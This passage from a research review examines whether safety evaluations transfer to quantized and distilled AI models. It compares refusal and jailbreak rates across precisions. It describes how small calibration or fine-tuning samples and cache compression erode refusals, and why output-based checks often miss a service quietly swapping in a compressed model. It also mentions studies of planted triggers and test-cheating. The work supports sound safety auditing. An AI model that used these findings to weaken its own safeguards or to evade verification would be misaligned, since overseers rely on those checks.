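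On the four-grade scale, gpt-oss reaches the fourth grade and K2 Thinking the third. Moonshot tested the right file, but its K2 Thinking announcement is in one way less informative than Meta's documents for the 4-bit Llama 3.2. Meta describes safety work on a closely related model, which users can treat as weak evidence about the 4-bit release. Moonshot's announcement gives them no comparable evidence. A developer that publishes only one precision knows which file to test for safety but still has to run the tests.

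*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, like OpenAI, tested its open-weight models, in this case Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, so the tests could also catch needless refusals. It also ran its own worst-case fine-tuning study and gave four outside organisations early access.

Even when a model is released in only one official format, others soon convert it. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* converts K3's expert weights from MXFP4 to INT4 and enlarges the groups that share a scale from 32 weights to 128. Moonshot had trained the weights for MXFP4's grid, and one unusually large weight now affects how 127 others are rounded. Its maker tested the conversion on four accuracy benchmarks, and all the scores were within two standard errors of the published results. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* is a similar conversion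 of an earlier Kimi model, which Moonshot had also released with 4-bit weights. Its score on MMLU fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. If Moonshot published refusal rates for its own files, users of these conversions would have only the results measured on those original files.

### Models that run behind a service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models only as services, so users never receive the weights. A company could test a model at 16 bits, serve it at 8 bits and change the format again a month later, all under the same name. A reader would need to know the precision of both the tested and the served model to apply the safety results in a system card. One sentence about precision was enough for gpt-oss because a downloaded file doesn't change. For a service, that sentence could go out of date, so the developer would also have to promise to keep the format or to repeat the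 tests after changing it.

Test conditions can also differ in ways other than precision. In some comparisons that Moonshot published with K3, requests that Claude Fable 5 refused under its usage policy went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. *Kimi K3* reports that this happened on 35% of tasks in one coding benchmark. At launch, Moonshot's chat mode for K2 Thinking used fewer tools than its benchmark runs, and the company warned on Kimi that users might not reproduce the published scores.

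Outsiders can check a downloadable file directly. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, rebuilt five faulty low-bit files from the original weights and found that every block of numbers matched, so the fault lay in the method of compression and not in a corrupted file. With a service, outsiders have only the replies to go on. Patodiya describes a method called model equality testing, which compares a service's replies with those of a reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, it tests the hypothesis

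$$P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)$$

Quantization shifts these probabilities slightly, so the test can detect it with enough replies. A related tool, Kimi Vendor Verifier, checks other companies' deployments of Kimi models.

Both approaches work best for open models, where anyone can run the published weights as a reference. For a closed model, outsiders can save replies and compare them with later ones. This may reveal a change, but the cause could be new weights, a new filter or new hidden instructions. It also can't show whether the service ever matched the tested model. Only the developer, or an auditor with access to its servers, can confirm the format.

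Small changes are also hard to detect. Suppose the reference model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and the served copy refuses 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,770 replies from each. If the company sends only a fifth of its traffic to the compressed copy, the difference shrinks to 0.6 points and the tester needs about 40,000 from each. Patodiya cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider substitutes a quantized model or switches models for only part of the traffic.

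Comparing the full text of replies uses more information than counting refusals, so it may need fewer samples. But it would also detect differences that don't make a model less safe overall, such as the churn in Kaya's 8-bit copies.

Provider filters can also distort safety tests. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. If a company switches to a compressed model that refuses fewer harmful requests, its filter may catch the extra harmful replies. An outside test would then miss the change in the weights, though users of that service would be about as well protected as before.

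## What developers report for distilled models

A distilled model is a new network rather than a quantized copy of an existing one, so it has to learn to refuse harmful requests from the training its developer gives it. Some developers test their distilled models separately, others rely on tests of a larger model, and a few publish no safety results for their distilled models.

### Borrowed tests for Llama 3.2

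Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are partly distilled. According to a third-party copy of the model card on Hugging Face, Meta used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets during pretraining. It then post-trained the small models themselves in several rounds, using example replies and preference training. Distillation transferred general knowledge from the larger models, while Meta directly trained the small ones to refuse.

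Meta ran "uplift" tests on Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to measure whether the models meaningfully increase what malicious actors can do with chemical and biological weapons. Meta writes that it has "determined that such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models". It doesn't give the outcome in that passage, so readers have to look for it in the Llama 3.1 documents.

This is a reasonable claim about capability. Llama 3.1 405B has about 126 times as many weights as the 3B model, and even Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than the 3B model on MMLU (69.4 to 63.4). If the 405B model did not meaningfully help attackers, the 3B model is very unlikely to.

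Meta warns that systems built on smaller models balance safety and helpfulness differently, which is a claim about safeguards. If the balance differs, the 70B model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the 3B model's. Meta can therefore be right both to carry over the weapons test results and to warn developers about refusals. Meta describes the 4-bit versions as equally safe, but they are one step further removed from the models tested for uplift.

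### DeepSeek's reports on R1 and its students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights, and six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion. It made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 49% of the samples as mathematics, 26% as code, about 1% each as science and logic, and 22% as general material such as writing, role-play and question answering. It lists no safety category, though the general material may contain some refusals because DeepSeek reused data from its earlier V3 model.

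DeepSeek generated the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples with a checkpoint from after R1's first round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless in a second round, using a reward model fitted to 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. It applied such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. Most of the distilled models' training data therefore came from a model that had not yet had this safety training.

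DeepSeek did not apply a reinforcement learning stage to the distilled models. It says its main aim was to demonstrate distillation, and it left that stage to the research community.

DeepSeek tested R1's safeguards at length. It used six public benchmarks, 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English, translations into 50 languages and 2,232 jailbreak templates. Here are R1's rates of unsafe replies on DeepSeek's own questions:

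| Test | R1 alone | R1 with DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Questions with jailbreak text added | 85.9% | 4.3% |

The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. People who download a model don't get this filter, although DeepSeek advises developers to build something similar.

None of the six distilled models appears in the safety results. DeepSeek tested them only on mathematics, science questions and programming. Some did well on these tests. For example, the 1.5B model scored 83.9 on a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6 for GPT-4o. These releases fall in the third grade of the four-grade scale, which means that only capability results were reported for them.

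R1 outscored all six students on each of those reasoning tests, so testing R1 for dangerous capabilities would have given a decent upper bound for the students. But the safety report contains only safeguard tests, so it has no dangerous-capability result to apply to them.

DeepSeek also warns in the paper that fine-tuning a public model can compromise its safety protections. It made the distilled models by fine-tuning other companies' public models, so the warning is a good reason to test them.

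### Independent tests of the distilled models

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, its 70B student, and the Llama 3.3 70B model that DeepSeek trained to make that student. GPT-4o judged whether replies were safe, but Llama 3.3 assigned the phishing scores, including its own.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | Distilled 70B | R1 (teacher) |
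|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, % safe | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, % safe | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| 500 requests to misuse a code-running tool, % safe | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| 200 phishing conversations, % with no attack | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Skill at phishing, from 0 to 5 | 1.61 | 1.96 | 2.89 |
| 250 harmless requests, % fully answered | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.0 |

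The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests with harmful requests. The 27-point gap on the code tool is too large to be chance, but the 4.8-point gap on cyberattacks could be, since that test had only 377 prompts. Results within the largest test varied by category. The student did 11 points better than Llama 3.3 on hate and toxicity, but more than 20 points worse in some other categories.

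On the largest test and on the code tool, the student was less safe than both its teacher, R1, and its starting model. A developer who had presented either model's score as valid for the student would have overstated its safety. The student's phishing skill fell between those of the other two models. These results cover only one student, but they fit the view that a teacher's capability can serve as an upper bound for the student's, while its safeguard scores can't serve as a lower bound.

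The student fully answered five fewer of the 250 harmless requests than Llama 3.3 did, so it did not become less safe simply by becoming more willing to answer everything.

Tests in Chinese gave a more mixed picture. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six students with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. One task was to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the other was to respond to risky requests. In this table, the first number in each cell is for the comparison model and the second for the distilled one, in per cent:

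| Distilled model | Risks identified correctly | Requests refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

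Zhang and colleagues emphasise that four of the six models got worse at identifying risks. But the rate of harmful replies also fell in four of the six. Every distilled model got worse at recognising discrimination, by 2 to 25 points, and refused fewer discriminatory requests than its comparison model.

In Chinese, the distilled 70B model refused more often than Llama 3.3 and gave harmful replies half as often. Zhou and colleagues tested the same model with other prompts and found it less safe. The languages used in the tests may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data helped the 8B Llama model, which had seen little Chinese before, and the same could be true of the 70B model.

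DeepSeek says it fine-tuned "foundation models", some of which may have been pretrained versions without safety training. In those cases, the before-and-after figures would compare two kinds of post-training rather than measure damage from distillation. The figures are still useful to someone choosing which of the two models to download.

The weaknesses were fairly easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 samples, a mixture of safety instructions and worked reasoning. Refusals rose by 17.6 points on average and harmful replies fell by 1.6, with no notable loss in reasoning. DeepSeek's own distillation set was sixteen times as large, so safety data on this scale would have added little to it.

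### Whether refusals pass to the student

Comparisons of finished products can't isolate the effect of distillation, because too much differs between them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran a controlled experiment with three small models that already refused harmful requests. Each had a larger teacher from the same developer. The training data were 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and the training minimised

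$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures the student's error on the reference answers, $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ was 0.5.

They trained each student in two ways, once with the data as plain text and once in chat format, which adds markers for the user's and assistant's turns. They always tested in chat format. The figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded, in per cent:

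| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

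Training on harmless data weakened refusals in all three student models, and chat-formatted data weakened them more in every row of the table. A developer could truthfully describe the training data as benign and still release a much less safe model.

Fine-tuning without distillation can also weaken a model's safety. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same chat data without a teacher, 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, slightly more than after distillation. For Llama on HarmBench, however, 22.5% of requests succeeded after fine-tuning alone, compared with 39.8% after distillation.

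They also conclude that the student's format matters much more than the teacher's, but their figures support this only weakly. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The large increase seems to occur only when both use chat format.

Adding refusals to the training data may not be enough to make a distilled model safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that small models trained on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to jailbreak, so a safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student. The paper hypothesizes that training magnified the teacher's small weaknesses (jailbreaks succeeded against it 3.1% of the time) and erased some of the students' earlier safety training.

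The distillation method also affects what a student model inherits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a planted trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students that learned from the teacher's text picked up little of this behaviour, while students that learned from its output probabilities could pick up much more. DeepSeek distilled from text, and Meta and Google DeepMind distilled from probabilities. The results apply only loosely to ordinary refusals, because harmful requests are not a rare, secret trigger.

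A student model can lose good behaviour and gain bad behaviour in the same training run, and developers cannot rule out such problems by reading the training data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a student acquired its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that students copy their teachers' errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more heavily on the teacher.

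### Small models behind a service

Companies that sell access to closed models usually also offer a small, cheap one, which may or may not be distilled. Anthropic, for example, introduces Claude Haiku 4.5 only as part of its "small, fast model class". Either way, readers need to know whether the company tested the small model or relied on tests of a larger one.

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 separately. The model's *System Card* (2025) covers its safeguards, alignment, safety when working autonomously, tendency to cheat on tests and potential to help make dangerous weapons. In the announcement, which CMSWire republished, Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5 showed a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, so a smaller model's safeguards are not always worse.

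The weapons tests also affected which precautions Anthropic applied to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at higher levels. It had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under level 3, but it found only limited weapons risks in Haiku 4.5 and released it under level 2. If Anthropic had applied Sonnet 4.5's result to Haiku, Haiku would have needed level 3 precautions.

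Meta had the opposite incentive with Llama 3.2. A developer whose large model has passed its weapons tests saves money by applying the result to the small one. If the large model has not passed, testing the small one separately may justify lighter precautions for it. Either choice can be sound for dangerous capabilities, but in both cases the developer has no similar incentive to measure the small model's refusals.

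Small models also improve quickly. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 scores 1,620 on a test of knowledge work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1,840 for the larger Sonnet 5.5. Tests of Haiku 4.5 therefore can't provide an upper bound for Haiku 5.5, though tests of Sonnet 5.5 might. The price has also fallen. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that the model costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the same as OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. At that price, developers can afford to send a small model many requests, so even a slightly lower refusal rate could mean many more harmful replies.

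### When a stronger model has already been assessed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for assessing and managing severe risks, also has to cover new models that are weaker than existing ones. Two system cards from 2026 show how the company applies it. Neither concerns a small model, but the reasoning would apply to one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic still tested the model's risk in several areas under the policy. It judged the alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model acts against its developer's or users' intentions) to be very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A comparison of capability alone would miss this increase.

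For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied more openly on its assessment of a stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 begins the risk assessment by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It adds that tests of Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties.

OpenAI's reliance on the larger gpt-oss model's dangerous-capability tests and Google DeepMind's case for streamlined testing of Gemma 3 both depend on knowing which model is more capable, and size alone doesn't establish that. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 72.6 on a mathematics competition, ahead of the distilled 70B model's 70.0, but trailed on hard science questions, with 62.1 against 65.2. A developer who wants to use a larger model's biology or hacking results as an upper bound should first show that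 the larger model is stronger in that field.

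## Whether the original model's safety results carry over

Meta calls its 4-bit Llama 3.2 models as safe as its other models, and Google reprints the ordinary Gemma 4 safety text for the QAT files. Neither company spells out why results from a 16-bit model should hold for a 4-bit one. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, describes this as the normal practice: developers evaluate at full precision, the compressed build inherits the evaluation, and people rarely recheck. The argument behind it seems to have four premises:

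1. Compression changes the weights only a little.
2. A small change in the weights makes only a small change in behaviour.
3. Compression adds no capability, so the original's dangerous-capability results are an upper limit for the copy.
4. Compression does not weaken safeguards, so the copy refuses at least as reliably as the original.

A developer needs only the premise about capability to carry over a biology or hacking result, but needs the premise about safeguards to carry over a refusal rate. The usual reasons for believing the safeguards premise are the claims about small changes. The argument suits quantization much better than distillation, which produces a new network.

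### How much the weights change

In the earlier Q4_0 example, rounding moved each of the five weights by at most 0.008, and the combined error was about 8% of the weights' combined size. Whether this is a small change depends on what it is compared with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Q-resafe* that quantization alters the weights more than slight fine-tuning does, which can itself weaken a model's refusals.

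The label on a file is only a rough guide to the size of the change. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured a "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build at 2.8, because their makers kept sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error, so two files with the same label can differ noticeably in how far they are from the original. (In the article, Ferrara describes labels as hiding extra compression, but the paper's measurements show the opposite.)

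For QAT files, the extra training changes the weights as well.

Behaviour can also change when the weights don't. Services often compress the key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for the text it has read so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Here are the shares of 520 harmful requests that four of them refused, in per cent:

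| Model | Uncompressed cache | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |

The rates barely changed at 4 bits, but at 2 bits refusals collapsed in all four models, even though the developer's weights were unchanged. A service can therefore run the tested weights and still behave differently from the tested model.

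### Why a small change can flip a reply

A model chooses each token by comparing scores, and a choice can be close or lopsided. Ferrara offers a simple model of this. Let $m$ be the lead that a refusing token has over a complying one in the original, and let $\sigma$ be the typical amount by which rounding shifts that lead. If the shifts are random and centred on zero, the chance that rounding reverses the choice is

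$$\Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles $\sigma$. A refusal with a lead of $3\sigma$ has a 0.13% chance of flipping, which rises to 6.7% with one bit fewer and 23% with two bits fewer. A refusal with four times that lead would still have only a 0.13% chance after losing two bits.

On this account, rounding should affect refusals of borderline requests but not refusals of blatantly harmful ones. Ferrara says the measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A larger study of social bias, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), supports it better. The study compared ten models with fifty quantized versions on thirteen datasets. Quantization changed 10–20% of answers when the original model was very unsure, but less than 2% on most datasets when it was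 confident.

Many of those changes cancelled out. On one set of multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score showed no significant change. Across the study, 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant after correction for multiple tests, split about equally between the two directions. The average therefore often carries over reasonably well, but it can hide differences between social groups. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

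In a similar case from the cache experiments, Xu and colleagues emphasise that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, or about 50 prompts. But the total number of refusals fell by only about six, so the model must have started refusing roughly 44 prompts that it had answered before.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that errors at 3 and 4 bits fall disproportionately on certain inputs. The errors of different methods were also strongly correlated (0.82 on average over 50 pairs of methods), so methods tend to have large errors on the same texts. That result concerns ordinary web text. If refusals worked the same way, one test of a 4-bit file would tell us a lot about the others.

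### Rounding against random changes of the same size

Kaya's experiments suggest that the original model's safety results don't carry over. To test whether any error as large as 4-bit rounding would affect refusals similarly, Kaya made seven fake versions of each weight matrix's rounding error. Three shuffled the real errors within each small group of weights, three replaced them with random noise of the same overall size, and one reversed the sign of every error.

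The comparison covered two models whose behaviour had shifted at 4 bits: Qwen2.5-3B on the forced-opening test, and Llama-3.2-3B on the jailbreak prompts described earlier. The figures are changes in the rate of compliance, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
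| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Random changes had almost no effect on average, and reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift. Neither reversed result was significant on its own, but each differed clearly from the result of real rounding. Kaya concludes that the shifts came from the particular pattern of the rounding error, not its size.

These results partly support the small-change premise. Behaviour changed fairly smoothly as Kaya scaled the error up and down, and the 8-bit copies showed no significant shift after correction. But 4-bit rounding isn't always small enough. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant. Even the six random versions, whose effects averaged close to zero, individually moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, which matters because a developer releases only one file.

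Llama's 4-bit copy complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and is weaker evidence than the main result.

Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ, which uses calibration data to protect important weights, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, shifted neither model. Kaya notes a similar pattern in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, where no Q4_K_M build changed refusals by more than 3 points but some other builds changed them by up to 57 points. A safety result for one 4-bit file therefore may not hold for another 4-bit file of the same model.

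A third model in the study, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift. Kaya tested only three small models, which is enough to show that such shifts occur but not how common they are.

### Capability as an upper limit

The premise about capability has much better support. Ferrara ran Qwen3.6-27B on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU knowledge test. The model scored 94.7% at 16 bits per weight, 95.2% at 5.2, 93.4% at 2.8 and 87.7% at 1.1. The small rise at 5.2 bits is the kind of variation expected between two nearly equal models. The model's score on school mathematics fell only from 98.7% to 96.7% between 16 and 1.1 bits.

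*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports larger losses in a smaller model. A plain 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 67.3% on MMLU, compared with 71.6% for the original. The 8-bit version gained 2.3 points on hard science questions, but that is only seven more correct answers out of 300.

QAT could in principle make a model more capable, because it includes training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a QAT method at 4 bits raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on one conversation test from 6.65 to 6.71, but lowered its score on another measure of usefulness from 71.4 to 66.5. The original model's score is therefore only an approximate upper limit for a QAT file. These were also general tests, so they support the premise only by analogy. Someone could in theory train a model on hacking during QAT without changing its MMLU score.

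The original's score may not be an upper limit for the copy if the original lost marks by refusing questions. In a biology test, for example, a copy that refuses less often could score higher without knowing any more biology. OpenAI dealt with this for gpt-oss by training the model not to refuse before measuring what it could do. Where the developer did not remove refusals or otherwise account for them, the original's score limits what the copy will do only if the copy's safeguards are intact, which is what needs to be established.

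### Less capable and more compliant

Refusing is a choice among replies that the model can already write, so a model that can write a phishing email needs no new knowledge to start complying with requests for one. Rounding the model's weights can therefore remove some knowledge and some refusals at once, leaving the copy less capable and less safe than the original.

The plain 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B behaved this way in the tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, who used 300 prompts for each row and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the judge. The figures are percentages:

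| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' harmless requests completed | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Deceptive requests carried out | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Harmful requests carried out (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

The plain 4-bit copy completed 25 fewer harmless requests and complied with 33 more deceptive ones, both substantial changes. The rise on SORRY-Bench was 13 prompts and could be chance. The AWQ copy was also somewhat less useful than the original but carried out fewer of the harmful requests, so lower capability doesn't predict whether a copy will comply with more harmful requests or fewer.

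Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that results changed more on the deception test than on SORRY-Bench because the deception test's requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey, while SORRY-Bench contains more severe violations. This is consistent with the idea that close decisions change first.

Results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, are harder to interpret. Its plain 4-bit copy was scored as complying with 77.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 56.7% for the original. But 42% of the copy's replies were incoherent, compared with 3.1% of the original's, and its score on a programming test dropped from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for an insult, it kept repeating itself about not "insinuating" anyone. Such replies are not refusals, but they don't help an attacker, and an automated judge may have counted some of them as compliance.

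### Extra training and calibration data

The largest safety losses come from methods that train the model as well as rounding it. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with three such methods, and gave each method a training sample of only ten examples. One sample contained ordinary harmless conversations, and another contained harmful instructions with harmful answers. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The original Llama complied with 0.3%. Its quantized versions did much worse:

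| Method | Harmless sample, 4 bits | Harmless sample, 8 bits | Harmful sample, 4 bits | Harmful sample, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM (PTQ with fine-tuning) | 18.5% | 17.1% | 77.4% | 75.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

With the harmless sample, Gemma rose from 9.2% to between 20.7% and 39.4% at 4 bits. A third sample, which paired innocuous-looking instructions with answers designed to make the model more compliant, was about as damaging as the openly harmful one. A developer who screens calibration data only for harmful words could miss such a sample.

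The extra training probably caused most of the safety loss that Chen and colleagues attribute to quantization. They stress that 4 bits is worse than 8, but with the harmless sample, moving from 8 bits to 4 made Llama at most 1.8 points less safe, while the 8-bit versions were already 15 to 41 points worse than the original. Kaya found no significant shift from 8-bit rounding alone, and harmless chat data also weakened refusals in the distillation experiments.

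With AWQ, which needs no fine-tuning, the 4-bit Llama complied with 42.4% of requests. That looks as bad as the QLoRA result, but the AWQ test used sampling settings chosen to make refusals fail. The unquantized model already complied with 29.8% of requests under those settings, so AWQ added 12.6 percentage points, which is still a real loss of safety.

In a 2025 audit that Kaya cites, researchers tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. They used four post-training quantization (PTQ) and two quantization-aware training (QAT) methods, and had people label 4,268 answers from full-precision and quantized models. Both PTQ and QAT could weaken safety. The QAT methods tended to do worse, but no method was consistently the safest across models, precisions and benchmarks.

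These findings are evidence against the assumption that QAT must preserve safeguards because it preserves quality, but they don't show that training during quantization harms safety regardless of the data. Chen and colleagues' own remedy involves more training. They use the original model to build a set of preferred and rejected replies, then adjust only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restored the quantized models to about the original's level of safety with little loss of usefulness.

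### Results that favour inheritance

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six sampling temperatures, which control how random the replies are. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, harmful requests succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at 16 bits, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

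Temperature was a bigger concern than quantization. At high temperature, the vulnerable models' decisions became much less stable, although average success rates often changed little. Prasad and Pal also found that quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. They conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. These findings are the best evidence that the refusal rate will carry over when a developer applies a standard method to a well-behaved original, but the developer still has to know that its model isn't one of the exceptions.

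Some apparent losses also shrink when researchers measure them more carefully. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* explains how a faulty test can produce a drop in refusals that never happened. If a model's true refusal rate is $\pi$, a detector reports

$$s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

where $s$ is the share of refusals that it catches and $c$ is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, it will report a fall from 72% to 64%.

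The study's first detector made such an error. It searched for set phrases and missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. With the corrected detector, the average share of harmful requests that eight models with under 2 billion parameters failed to refuse rose by 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the estimated rise in actual harmful compliance was 2.6 points. The calibration used 100 labelled responses, and the two annotators often disagreed about them at first. Results also varied widely between models. By the corrected detector, one model's failures to refuse rose by 18.5 points, three others had smaller significant rises, and none had a significant fall.

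### Open-ended answers in eight languages

The strongest null result for a larger model comes from a paper whose headline is that quantized models are biased. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B across a very wide range of compression. Refusals and multiple-choice answers stayed almost perfectly flat. Then Ferrara asked open-ended questions in eight languages, such as how a landlord should handle tenants who are behind on rent when some are students and some are middle-aged. Two different judge models looked for stereotypes in the answers:

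| Measure, in per cent | 16 bits per weight | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Safe requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Unbiased choice in multiple-choice questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotype in open answer, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotype in open answer, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

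About one answer in four was stereotyped, which is worrying, and the refusal and multiple-choice tests did not detect it. That rate alone does not show whether compression caused any of the stereotyping. The rate stayed roughly flat from 5.2 bits down to 1.1 when Claude judged the answers, but nearly doubled, from a far lower level, when Qwen3-8B did. Ferrara treats the increase as provisional and trusts Claude's judgments more, because Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as the model under test.

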